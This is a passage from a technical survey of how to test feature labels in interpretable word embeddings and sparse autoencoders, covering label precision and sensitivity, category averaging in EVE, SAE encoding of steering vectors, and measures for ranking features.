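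The first column shows roughly how much this matters. With 30 categories, only 30 of the 110 dimensions can still match the category they were built from. If those 30 still average about 71, the other 80 must average about 27 to give the overall average of 38.9. That 27 is still well above GloVe's 8.4, partly because SEMCAT's categories share many words.

In a fairer test, Şenel and colleagues computed the weights from 60% of each category's words and checked whether the remaining 40% ranked high in the right dimension. The weights again did better than the means, even when limited to the 25 largest for each category.

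Vectors that are useless for other purposes can also easily get a high score. In their work on the thesaurus-based dimensions, Şenel and colleagues projected GloVe vectors onto the vectors of 300 random words. The projected vectors scored 47.6 on a later version of the score, which also gives credit for part of a category, compared with 29.2 for the original GloVe vectors. But accuracy on semantic analogies fell from 79% to 3%. Projecting onto a word's vector tends to put similar words at the top of the list, which raises the score regardless of what else is lost.

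A dimension with a clear theme still gets a low score if SEMCAT has no matching list. If a label names one of the categories, the score for that category is a better test of the label than the maximum score.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Testing the label itself takes two measurements. Let $A$ be the set of texts on which a feature is active, and $L$ the set of texts to which its label applies. Then

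$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Precision is low if the feature also fires where the label doesn't apply. Sensitivity is low if the feature stays silent on texts that fit the label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with a small example why both are necessary. (They treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so they call the first quantity recall and the second precision.) A unit in an image model is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Four candidate labels get these scores:

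| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column is the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on every measure. Perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the label describes them. This measures only precision, so "animal" would score as well as "pet".

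Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 evaluation measures by taking a correct label and either removing half of its cases at random or adding extra ones. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. Only five did, including overlap, the correlation between label and activation, and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

Labels written by language models are more often too broad than too narrow. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also attributes this to a lack of near misses in the sample. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", but the sample never includes "Tom" without "Hello", the label will probably leave out the "Hello" condition. In an informal check, a language model turned some of the labels into search patterns, and a program compared these with the activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect,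 and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Some labels fit their features very poorly. In *SAGE*, a feature labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" activates on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". In *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written to fit the label "web development instructions" didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Readers who saw that label in an explanation of a set of texts would think the texts were about websites.

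The two measurements also apply to dimensions defined in advance, but the result depends on how readers interpret the labels. In EVE, espresso has a positive value for "Pizza". This counts against precision only if readers expect the label to mean membership rather than closeness in Wikipedia's network.

### Features that miss their own cases

When a text fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. To distinguish these cases, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They collected 15 excerpts that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, also showing the model the feature's automatically generated label made the new texts less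 likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Most of the 1,347 features in a Gemma 2 SAE that scored as highly interpretable on an automatic test did well, but 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, chance may account for some of the 82 but is very unlikely to explain the 23. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time.

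Poor imitation also doesn't seem to explain why some texts failed to activate a feature. In a blind comparison, annotators rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features but only 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages exclude rare features and those that depend on a long context. In the largest SAEs, 79% of the features were excluded, so the averages for those SAEs may be too high.

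One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because a feature for algebra activates instead. A set of algebra texts could then have a low mean for "mathematics".

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied a different cause in TopK SAEs, which score all features for each input and keep only the $k$ highest. They defined the sensitivity of feature $i$ as the probability that it remains active when a text $x$ is paraphrased as $x'$:

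$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big]$$

where $A_i(x)=1$ means that the feature is active on $x$. They enlarged an SAE for GPT-2 from 3,072 features with $k=32$ to 12,288 with $k=128$. The sensitivity of rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For features active on at least half of the inputs, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

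They then varied $k$ and the number of features separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 64 and 128 reduced the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.591 and 0.497, while changing the number of features made almost no difference. With a larger $k$, many scores lie close together around the cut-off, so a slight change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, just within the cut-off, dropped to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

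Huang and colleagues added a training term that compares each text with a paraphrase. If a feature is active on the original text, the term keeps it ranked above its close competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. The term helped slightly with a Qwen model and not at all with Gemma. They also note that some rare features may stand for a particular wording and, if so, should switch off when the wording changes.

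The two studies disagree about what makes an SAE less sensitive. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with more features in total and rose with more features active at once. Huang and colleagues found no clear effect of the total number of features, and lower sensitivity with more active at once, at least for rare features. The type of SAE can't fully explain the disagreement, since Tian and colleagues saw their pattern across several types. The studies also differ in their test texts, the features they include, and whether they look at single tokens or averages over a text. Measuring the sensitivity of the features in use is therefore safer than inferring it from the size of the SAE.

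Low sensitivity can keep a label out of an explanation. If every text in a set is about refunds but the refund feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, the feature will be active in only about half of them. A less common concept with a more reliable feature could then rank higher.

### Making sense of a whole vector

Even if every label is accurate, a reader may be unable to combine them into a description. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, use the term "vector-level interpretability" to mean that a speaker can make sense of a word's active dimensions together. They suggest aiming for about ten active dimensions per word, based on how many features people list when describing a concept and how many items they can hold in memory.

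Researchers tested how well word embeddings work when only the $k$ largest values in each vector are kept and the rest are set to zero. They used two sparse embeddings: SPINE, an autoencoder applied to word2vec, and SINr, whose dimensions are groups of words that often occur together. Agreement with human similarity ratings held up down to about 50 active dimensions, and for SINr it improved at first. It dropped with ten, though the vectors still retained much of the information.

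One of the three strongest SINr dimensions for "mint" has "oregano" and "diced" among its top words, another has the guitar makers "Gibson" and "Ibanez", and the third has "minting" and "coinages". A reader who thinks of guitars in mint condition can account for all three. SPINE's third dimension for the same word has "dial", "screams", "vibration" and "spadefoot", which Guillot and colleagues couldn't explain.

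They did not test vector-level interpretability on people and leave the design of such a test to future work. A second task by Chang and colleagues, topic intrusion, could be adapted for this. Participants saw the title and opening of a document along with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the document's strongest topics and one was an intruder. The score compares the intruder's share of the document with the share of the topic the participant picked:

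$$TLO_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(\log \theta_{d,\text{intruder}} - \log \theta_{d,\text{choice}(s)}\big)$$

A participant who finds the intruder contributes 0 to the score. One who rejects a topic with a share of 0.2 when the intruder's share is 0.01 contributes −3.0, so rejecting an important topic lowers the score more than rejecting a minor one. Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly. A similar test for a category could show participants some of its members, three of its top labels and one label with a low mean.

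### Auditing the labels in one explanation

An explanation usually shows about ten labels, so checking them is practical even if the embedding has thousands of dimensions. The check should rely on examples that weren't used to write the labels.

1. Hide the label and run an intruder test, with examples from the middle of the range as well as the top. Include the values that the category's members actually have. If people can't find the intruder, remove the label from the explanation.
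2. Show the label and 20 random examples on which the dimension is active, and count how many fit. Even if all 20 do, the true precision could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
3. Write or collect 20 new examples that fit the label, including close variants such as "won't" for a feature that fires on "can't". If the dimension is inactive on many of them, narrow the label and repeat both counts.
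4. If no narrower wording helps, mark the dimension as unreliable. A high value may still be informative, but a low one is not evidence that the concept is absent.
5. Show people some members of the category with the remaining labels and one false label. If they can't pick out the false one, the list doesn't describe the category to them, even if each label is accurate.

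## Averaging a category and reading off its top features

Once the labels fit their dimensions, describing a category only requires averaging its members' vectors and sorting the dimensions by their average values. Qureshi and Greene published this procedure as Algorithm 2 of their paper on EVE, where they used it to explain the groups in their clustering task. Algorithms 1 and 3 generate explanations for the intruder and ranking tasks.

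### Average, then sort

Algorithm 2 starts from all the items of one topic type, such as 100 dishes, and their division into groups, such as five cuisines of 20 dishes each. It then runs as follows:

1. Average the vectors of all the items.
2. Sort the labels by their value in this average, from highest to lowest.
3. For each group, average the vectors of its members.
4. Sort the labels by their value in the group's average.
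5. Return the sorted list for all the items and the one for each group.

Qureshi and Greene sort by what they call informativeness. In this algorithm it is simply the size of the mean value, $m_k(C)$ for label $k$ and group $C$. The average of all the items serves only to produce its own list, and nothing subtracts it from the group averages. With five groups of equal size, it equals the average of the group means:

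$$m_k(\text{all}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{g=1}^{5} m_k(C_g)$$

A label that occurs in only one cuisine therefore keeps a fifth of its value in the overall list.

The table gives the top six labels for all the dishes and for four of the cuisines. Labels are Wikipedia categories unless marked as articles.

| All dishes | Italian | Mexican | Pakistani | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vietnamese cuisine | italian cuisine | mexican cuisine | pakistani cuisine | swedish cuisine |
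| swedish cuisine | cuisine of lombardy | tortilla-based dishes | indian cuisine | finnish cuisine |
| mexican cuisine | types of pasta | cuisine of the southwestern united states | indian desserts | swedish cuisine (article) |
| italian cuisine | pasta | cuisine of the western united states | pakistani breads | desserts |
| dumplings | dumplings | list of mexican dishes (article) | iranian breads | sweden (article) |
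| pakistani cuisine | italian-american cuisine | maize dishes | pakistani meat dishes | potato dishes |

Most of these labels are apt. Someone who saw only "tortilla-based dishes" and "maize dishes" could probably guess the cuisine. "Dumplings" is near the top only for the Italian dishes, but it ranks above "pakistani cuisine" in the overall list, probably because several cuisines contribute a little to it.

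### When the top label is the group's own name

For each of the five cuisines, the first label is the name of the cuisine. If a clustering program had produced the Italian dishes as an unnamed group, "italian cuisine" would be the most useful label on the list. But a reader who already knows the dishes are Italian learns nothing from it.

The same problem arises in concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score an image on a set of named concepts and then choose a class from those scores alone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) deletes concepts that are too similar to a class name, because otherwise the explanation could be that an image shows a cat because it is a cat. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) still uses a similar filter, which discards every candidate concept that contains a class name. It also removes near-duplicates, which are concepts whose text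 embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an earlier concept.

Deleting labels that name the category can make a ranked list worse. Without the two "swedish cuisine" entries, the top label for the Swedish dishes would be "finnish cuisine", which is more misleading than a circular label. It is safer to print the circular label as a heading and list the other labels under it. Removing near-duplicates is less risky, and dropping either "types of pasta" or "pasta" would free a line for something new.

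### Recorded pronunciations and British cities

The same steps worked less well on the European cities. These are the top labels for all 100 cities and for three of the five countries:

| All cities | France | Great Britain | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefectures in france | prefectures in france | articles including recorded pronunciations (uk english) | university towns in spain |
| university towns in germany | port cities and towns on the french atlantic coast | county towns in england | populated coastal places in spain |
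| members of the hanseatic league | cities in france | metropolitan boroughs | roman sites in spain |
| articles including recorded pronunciations (uk english) | subprefectures in france | university towns in the united kingdom | port cities and towns on the spanish atlantic coast |
| capitals of former nations | world heritage sites in france | populated places established in the 1st century | tourism in spain |
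| german state capitals | communes of nord (french department) | fortified settlements | mediterranean port cities and towns in spain |

An invented example shows how the maintenance category for articles with a sound clip can come first for Great Britain. Suppose each of the 20 articles belongs to 20 categories. Each category then keeps half of its 1/20 share of the score, or 0.025. If 15 of the articles have a sound clip, the maintenance category has a mean of 15/20 × 0.025 = 0.019. A category for the towns of one county, with two of the cities in it, has a mean of 0.0025. These figures leave out score arriving from neighbouring categories and the final scaling. When the categories about the cities are narrow, a category that most of the articles share can rank first even if it has nothing to do with cities.

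Qureshi and Greene suggest filtering out unwanted labels. They removed four administrative categories at the start, and for the city task they suggest also excluding historical articles and categories, because labels such as "capitals of former nations" connect cities in different countries. That rule would not remove the labels about recorded pronunciations. Different topics also need different filters. For films, they suggest excluding categories about locations, but the same filter would remove most of the useful labels for cities.

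*Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations* (2018) proposes a more general filter, which removes every category whose members are not all things of one type. The category "Stanford University", for example, covers anything related to the university, and none of its members is "a Stanford University". Articles with sound clips can be about cities, people or food, so this filter should remove the maintenance category without anyone having to list it. It would probably also remove some informative labels, such as "tourism in spain".

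Filtering a label out of the printed list only hides a real reason why EVE finds the British cities similar, because the dimension still counts in every cosine. If the category is removed before the vectors are built, its score goes to the article's other categories, and the list still matches the similarities.

### Subtracting an outsider

Algorithm 1 describes an intruder query, in which EVE has picked one of five items as the outsider. It averages the vectors, then subtracts the outsider's vector $u$ from the mean $m$ to describe the group, and the mean from the outsider's vector to describe the outsider:

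$$\text{group}_k = m_k - u_k, \qquad \text{outsider}_k = u_k - m_k$$

Each list is the other one upside down, so the algorithm really produces one ranking and prints both ends. Qureshi and Greene describe $m$ as the mean of all the vectors, which would include the outsider's own. This doesn't affect the order. If $g$ is the mean of the other four items, then $m = (4g+u)/5$ and

$$m - u = \tfrac{4}{5}(g - u)$$

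EVE correctly picked the snake as the odd one out from hawk, penguin, gull, parrot and snake. The top labels for the snake include "snakes", "squamata" (the order of snakes and lizards) and "venomous snakes". Those for the group include "falconiformes", "birds of prey", "seabirds", "parrots" and "gulls". The label "birds" is missing from the group's top nine, and most of those nine fit only one or two of the animals. A label that belongs to only one of the four birds still keeps a quarter of its value in their mean. The snake's list also has "predators" and "carnivorous animals". Hawks eat meat too, so these labels come from how Wikipedia files its articles, not from a difference between the animals.

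In one film query, which contained four horror films and the science fiction film *Children of Men*, EVE wrongly picked *Final Destination*, one of the horror films. Labels for the remaining four included "post-apocalyptic films" and "films based on science fiction novels", which apply to both *Children of Men* and the horror film *I Am Legend*. The labels for *Final Destination* included "films shot in vancouver", "films shot in toronto" and "films set in new york". Qureshi and Greene conclude that locations caused the error, which is why they propose a filter.

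But the lists don't establish this. EVE chose the outsider by adding cosines, and Algorithm 1 doesn't calculate how much each label contributed to those sums. Rerunning the query without the location dimensions would show whether they caused the error. The top label for the other four films is "english-language films", although *Final Destination* is in English too. Either the film's article lacked that category or its score was divided among more categories.

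### Multiplying an item by a weighted mean

Algorithm 3 explains why an item ranks where it does for a query such as "Classical music". It multiplies each of the $n$ vectors $x_i$, including the query's own, by its cosine similarity $s_i$ to the query, and averages the results:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,x_{ik}$$

Label $k$ then gets the score $b_k\,x_{jk}$ for item $j$. (The published pseudocode uses a matrix product here, which would give a single number, but sorting the labels requires a separate product for each.) A label ranks high if it has a high value both for the item and for the items most similar to the query.

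Beethoven ranked first for "Classical music", with labels such as "romantic composers" and "composers for piano". The highest-ranked musician from the wrong group was Herbie Hancock, who came 18th. Hancock's list includes "american jazz composers" and the article "classical music". Qureshi and Greene point out that he had a classical education.

The list also includes the article "herbie hancock". This is possible because Hancock's own vector is part of the weighted mean. Since no value in EVE is negative, every label of item $j$ scores at least

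$$\frac{s_j\,x_{jk}^2}{n}$$

even if no other musician has it. The same effect may have put "university of kiel faculty" and "university of kiel alumni" on the list for the chemist Kurt Alder. Leaving the item out of the mean would prevent it.

### What the mean hides

All three algorithms rely on a mean, which hides how a label's values are spread over the members, as in these three invented cases for a category of ten:

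| Label | Values | Mean | Members that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 for every member | 0.05 | 100% |
| B | 0.1 for five members, 0 for five | 0.05 | 50% |
| C | 0.5 for one member, 0 for nine | 0.05 | 10% |

Algorithm 2 would rank all three equally, although only A describes the whole category. B describes a subgroup. The Spanish cities probably contain two subgroups, because their list has one label for Atlantic ports and another for Mediterranean ports, and few cities lie on both coasts, while neither label describes Madrid.

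The list for the Vietnamese dishes may contain a label like C. Its sixth entry is the article "thit kho tau", a dish of braised pork and eggs. If that dish was one of the 20 members, its self-link could have put it on the list almost on its own, because a self-link is always the largest value in the article half of a vector.

Scaling makes it more likely that a label found in only one member ranks above a label that most members share. Each EVE vector sums to 1, so if an item has $r$ non-zero dimensions, their average value is $1/r$. Suppose a category consists of 19 famous dishes with 1,000 non-zero dimensions each and one obscure dish with ten. A typical value is then 0.001 for a famous dish and 0.1 for the obscure one. A label that only the obscure dish has gets a mean of 0.1/20 = 0.005, which is higher than the 19 × 0.001/20 = 0.00095 for a label that all 19 famous dishes share.

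The simplest safeguard is to report, next to each mean, the share of members that have the feature. When no value is negative, the mean is the product of this share, $p_k$, and the average value among the members that have the feature:

$$m_k(C) = p_k(C)\cdot \bar{x}^{+}_k(C)$$

Seeing both factors lets a reader tell A from C. What counts as having a feature depends on the embedding. In EVE, a non-zero value is too loose a test, because a category can get one from a neighbour several hops away. It would be better to count only the members whose articles belong directly to the category or share a link with the labelled article. For SAE features, Jiang and colleagues count a document if the feature is active on more than one token, and they compare sets of documents by the share of documents that count instead of by mean activations.

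The share does not help with circular or maintenance labels, which still need a filter. "Italian cuisine" presumably has a share close to 100%, and the labels for recorded pronunciations may come close too.

### Encoding before averaging

If the labelled vectors come from dense ones, there are two ways to get a labelled mean. One can convert each member's dense vector and average the results, or average the dense vectors and convert the average. For a linear conversion, the two are equivalent. *Classifying Unordered Feature Sets with Convolutional Deep Averaging Networks* (2017) gives the short derivation:

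$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(W^{\top}x_i + b\big) = W^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\Big) + b$$

POLAR's axes between opposites are a linear conversion, so the order makes no difference there. An SAE is not linear, because its encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose that, before this step, a feature has the value 6 for one member of a category and −1 for each of the other nine. Encoding first gives one 6 and nine zeros, with a mean of 0.6. Averaging first gives −0.3, which becomes 0, and the feature disappears from the description. With ReLU, averaging first can lower a feature's value but never raise it:

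$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\Big) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{ReLU}(z_i)$$

Some SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant that sets everything below a positive threshold to zero. Averaging first can then give a value that is too high or too low. For example, with a threshold of 2, the values 3 and 1.9 become 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.5, but averaging them first gives 2.45, which is above the threshold and stays unchanged.

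An average is also an unusual input for an SAE trained on the activations of single tokens. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with task vectors in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They made each vector by giving a language model prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small" and averaging its activations at the arrows. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model find opposites without any examples in the prompt. When they fed task vectors to an SAE, more than ten features were active on average, and most were irrelevant to the task. The SAE's reconstructions were also noticeably less effective than the original vectors at making the model perform the task.

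They therefore used the SAE's output only as a starting point and adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|_1$$

The first term is the model's error on the task with the reconstructed vector added, and the second favours using few features. The method cut the number of active features by 50% to 80% while preserving the vector's effect. It needs a task that the model can get right or wrong, which a set of Italian dishes does not provide.

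### When the input is a difference

The results are worse if one subtracts a baseline before using the SAE. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied vectors of this kind, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their main example was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay. For each question $x$, they appended the corrigible answer $y_+$ or the other answer $y_-$, read the activations $a$ at the answer's letter, and averaged the differences over the set of questions $X$:

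$$v = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\big]$$

They then fed $v$ to an SAE with 16,384 features for a small Gemma model. For comparison, they also fed it a vector of zeros, which contains no information at all. The table gives the activation of each feature that made the top five for at least one of the two vectors, with a dash where it missed the other's top five:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
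|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 12695 | 22.6 | – |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| 15471 | – | 11.8 |

Four of the five features are the same, with almost the same activations. They come from the encoder's constants $b_{\text{enc}}$, which are all that remains when the input is zero. Ordinary activations have a strongly negative component in the direction of feature 4888, whatever the text, and the SAE learned a large positive constant to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Making $v$ longer doesn't help, because it can't restore the missing component. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and features 4888 and 15603 came first and second every time.

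A difference also has negative parts, which an SAE cannot represent. For corrigibility, 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt were stronger on the negative prompts, those with the non-corrigible answer. The SAE gives such features a value of zero, as if they were irrelevant. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues found that between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt were stronger on the negative prompts.

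Negative parts can activate the wrong features. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so $v$ points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either the positive or the negative prompts, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of 14004. A vector pointing away from 14004 therefore points partly towards 3517, and the SAE activated 3517. Someone reading the labels would have found a concept almost absent from both sets of prompts.

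Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each activation first and subtracting afterwards. With $f_k$ for the value of feature $k$, this gives

$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[f_k(a(x,y_+)) - f_k(a(x,y_-))\big]$$

The SAE then encodes only ordinary activations, and $\delta_k$ can be negative. They used this calculation to count the negative features but left a full test to later work. However, each pair needs two encodings, so the SAE's errors enter twice. A vector built this way also has not yet been shown to change the model's behaviour as the original does.

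A category mean minus a baseline is also a difference of averages, so an SAE should encode the category's members and the baseline's members one by one before any averaging or subtraction. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), on models that control robots, includes a comparison method that follows this order. It encodes every activation, groups the results by how the robot's attempt ended, and then takes the means.

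For texts, the order also matters at the token level. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on search engines, encodes each token and then sums each feature's values over the text. Taking each feature's maximum instead, as Jiang and colleagues do, made the search results slightly but consistently worse, perhaps because it ignores repeated weaker activations. However, summing gives long texts more weight, which is a disadvantage when describing a category.

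### Training an SAE on averages or differences

The advice to encode first doesn't apply to an SAE trained on averages. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes one that takes the mean activation of a stretch of text as input and learns to reconstruct it. Such an SAE can encode the average of a passage directly. But each passage comes from one document, so an average over 20 separate texts could still be unlike the averages in its training data.

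In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took activations from biomedical answers and subtracted from each the most similar activation from general answers. They then trained a small SAE with 16 features on the individual differences. In one setting, four features remained after they filtered out unclear, irrelevant and overlapping ones. The four labels concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and diseases.

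Hiramatsu and colleagues compared these features with the ordinary averaged difference. They added each vector to the model's activations while it answered 128 general questions, and had a language model name the main concept this introduced into each answer. With the averaged difference, the concepts ranged from immune signalling and mouse models to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The concepts' average similarity was 0.205 with the averaged difference and 0.329 with the separate features. The features did better in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset, although the filtering accounts for part of the gain.

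An average can also combine features that have opposing effects. When Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted safe answers from unsafe ones, some of the resulting features represented refusing a request or calling it illegal. In three of four settings, adding the averaged "unsafe" vector did not make the model more likely to answer harmful requests, probably because the refusal features counteracted the others.

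## Choosing the measure that ranks the features

EVE sorts labels by their category means to find the most informative ones. Another measure can put a different label first for the same vectors.

### Four features and three rankings

The table below uses invented numbers to compare four Italian dishes with a large set of other dishes. The second and third columns each give the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread.

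| Feature | Italian dishes | Other dishes | Difference in means | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.58 (0.10) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Italian cuisine | 0.40 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.38 | 3.30 |
| pasta | 0.30 (0.52) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| Lombardy | 0.10 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.10 | 3.13 |

By raw means, the order is food, Italian cuisine, pasta, Lombardy. "Food" comes first although it fits the other dishes almost as well. The difference in means puts "food" last, after Italian cuisine, pasta and Lombardy. The last column gives the Bhattacharyya distance, which Şenel and colleagues used to match dimensions to categories. It produces the same order as the difference in means, except that Lombardy comes before pasta.

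Let $\mu$ be a mean and $\sigma^2$ a variance, the square of the standard deviation, with $C$ for the category and $R$ for the rest. If the values follow a normal distribution, the distance is

$$B = \frac{1}{4}\ln\left[\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_R^2} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_C^2} + 2\right)\right] + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_R)^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_R^2}$$

The first term compares the spreads and is 0 when they are equal. The second compares the means, relative to the spreads. For "Italian cuisine", the variances are 0.01 and 0.0016, which gives

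$$B = \tfrac14\ln\left[\tfrac14(6.25+0.16+2)\right] + \tfrac14\cdot\frac{0.38^2}{0.0116} = 0.19 + 3.11 = 3.30$$

"Food" and "Lombardy" each have equal spreads, so only the second term counts. It is ¼ × 0.02²/0.02 = 0.005 for "food" and ¼ × 0.10²/0.0008 = 3.13 for "Lombardy". For "pasta", one of the four dishes has the value 1.2 and the other three have 0. The variance is therefore 0.27, compared with 0.0004 for the other dishes:

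$$B = \tfrac14\ln\left[\tfrac14(675+0.0015+2)\right] + \tfrac14\cdot\frac{0.29^2}{0.2704} = 1.28 + 0.08 = 1.36$$

About 94% of this score comes from the variance term. The distance correctly reflects that Italian dishes vary more in "pasta" than other dishes do, but a reader who sees "pasta" on the list will assume that it describes most Italian dishes.

"Lombardy" almost ties with "Italian cuisine" because all four dishes have nearly the same value for it, even though its difference in means is only about a quarter as large. The distance also does not depend on units. Multiplying every dish's value for one feature by ten would multiply the difference in means by ten and leave the distance unchanged. This helps in a dense embedding, where dimensions can have quite different scales. But if the values are already comparable, as probabilities are, the distance discards the information that one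 feature is much stronger than another.

### Why means mislead in dense vectors

Şenel and colleagues chose the distance because of two problems with means in GloVe. Words in their "jobs" category average 0.38 in dimension 221 and 0.44 in dimension 57, while the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 and −0.05. Almost any set of words would average about 0.38 in dimension 221, so only dimension 57 distinguishes jobs. Subtracting a baseline is enough to solve the first problem.

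The variance does matter in their other example. Words in the "car" category average −0.08 in dimension 133, close to the vocabulary's −0.04, but their standard deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the vocabulary. Şenel and colleagues suggest that this tight grouping may mean the dimension encodes something about cars. With their figures, the formula gives a distance of 0.164, of which 0.161 comes from the variance term. This is substantial, since the highest of the 33,000 distances between their dimensions and categories is 0.63.

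Such a result is hard to use in an explanation. If dimension 133 had the label "size", the result would mean that words for cars have values for size that are average and vary little. A ranked list of labels wouldn't show this, and readers would conclude that cars are large. The distance is also the same whether the category's mean is above or below the baseline. A sensible list of labels would include only features with a higher mean than the baseline and show the two terms separately.

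The formula assumes normally distributed values, so it suits GloVe, where a statistical test found no significant departure from normality in 255 of the 300 dimensions. Sparse labelled vectors consist mostly of zeros, so they do not meet this assumption. If no dish outside the category had a non-zero value for "Lombardy", $\sigma_R^2$ would be 0 and the distance infinite, however small the values inside the category. For data far from normal, Şenel and colleagues suggest a measure that does not assume normality, such as Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

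The best evidence for using the distance is the test on held-out words described earlier. The 25 largest distance weights for each category recovered more of those words than category means did with any number of weights from 5 to 300.

However, this comparison changed both the weights and the vectors. Şenel and colleagues applied the distance weights to standardised vectors, where each dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but applied the category means to the raw vectors. Standardising already removes the problem in the "jobs" example, so it may account for some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would use the mean of the standardised vectors, which they did not test. Also, weights score well on this test if they separate members from other words, which is not quite the same as describing the members.

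### Features that are either on or off

For yes/no features, the simplest comparison subtracts the share of yes answers in the baseline from the share in the category. Two other common measures are mutual information and the log-odds ratio. Mutual information is

$$I = \sum_{f,c} P(f,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(f,c)}{P(f)\,P(c)}$$

where $f$ records whether an item has the feature and $c$ whether it belongs to the category. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is 0 if they are independent. The log-odds ratio compares the odds of a yes in the two groups. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the shares,

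$$\delta = \ln\frac{p_C}{1-p_C} - \ln\frac{p_R}{1-p_R}$$

Here is an invented example with 20 Italian dishes and 980 others:

| Feature | Italian (of 20) | Other (of 980) | Difference in shares | Mutual information | Log-odds ratio | z-score with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian cuisine | 18 | 49 | 0.85 | 0.065 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| savoury | 19 | 539 | 0.40 | 0.012 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| pasta | 7 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
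| Lombardy | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.011 | infinite | 1.2 |

The difference in shares ranks "savoury" above "pasta". Mutual information reverses their order, because more than half of all the dishes are savoury, while very few dishes outside the category contain pasta. The log-odds ratio ranks "Lombardy" first, based on two dishes.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found both kinds of distortion when they looked for words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. By the difference in shares, the most Democratic word was "to" and the most Republican was "the". These words are so common that a small, accidental variation produces a large difference. Odds ratios instead favoured rare words. The odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, so it ranked as more Republican than "baby", at 5.4.

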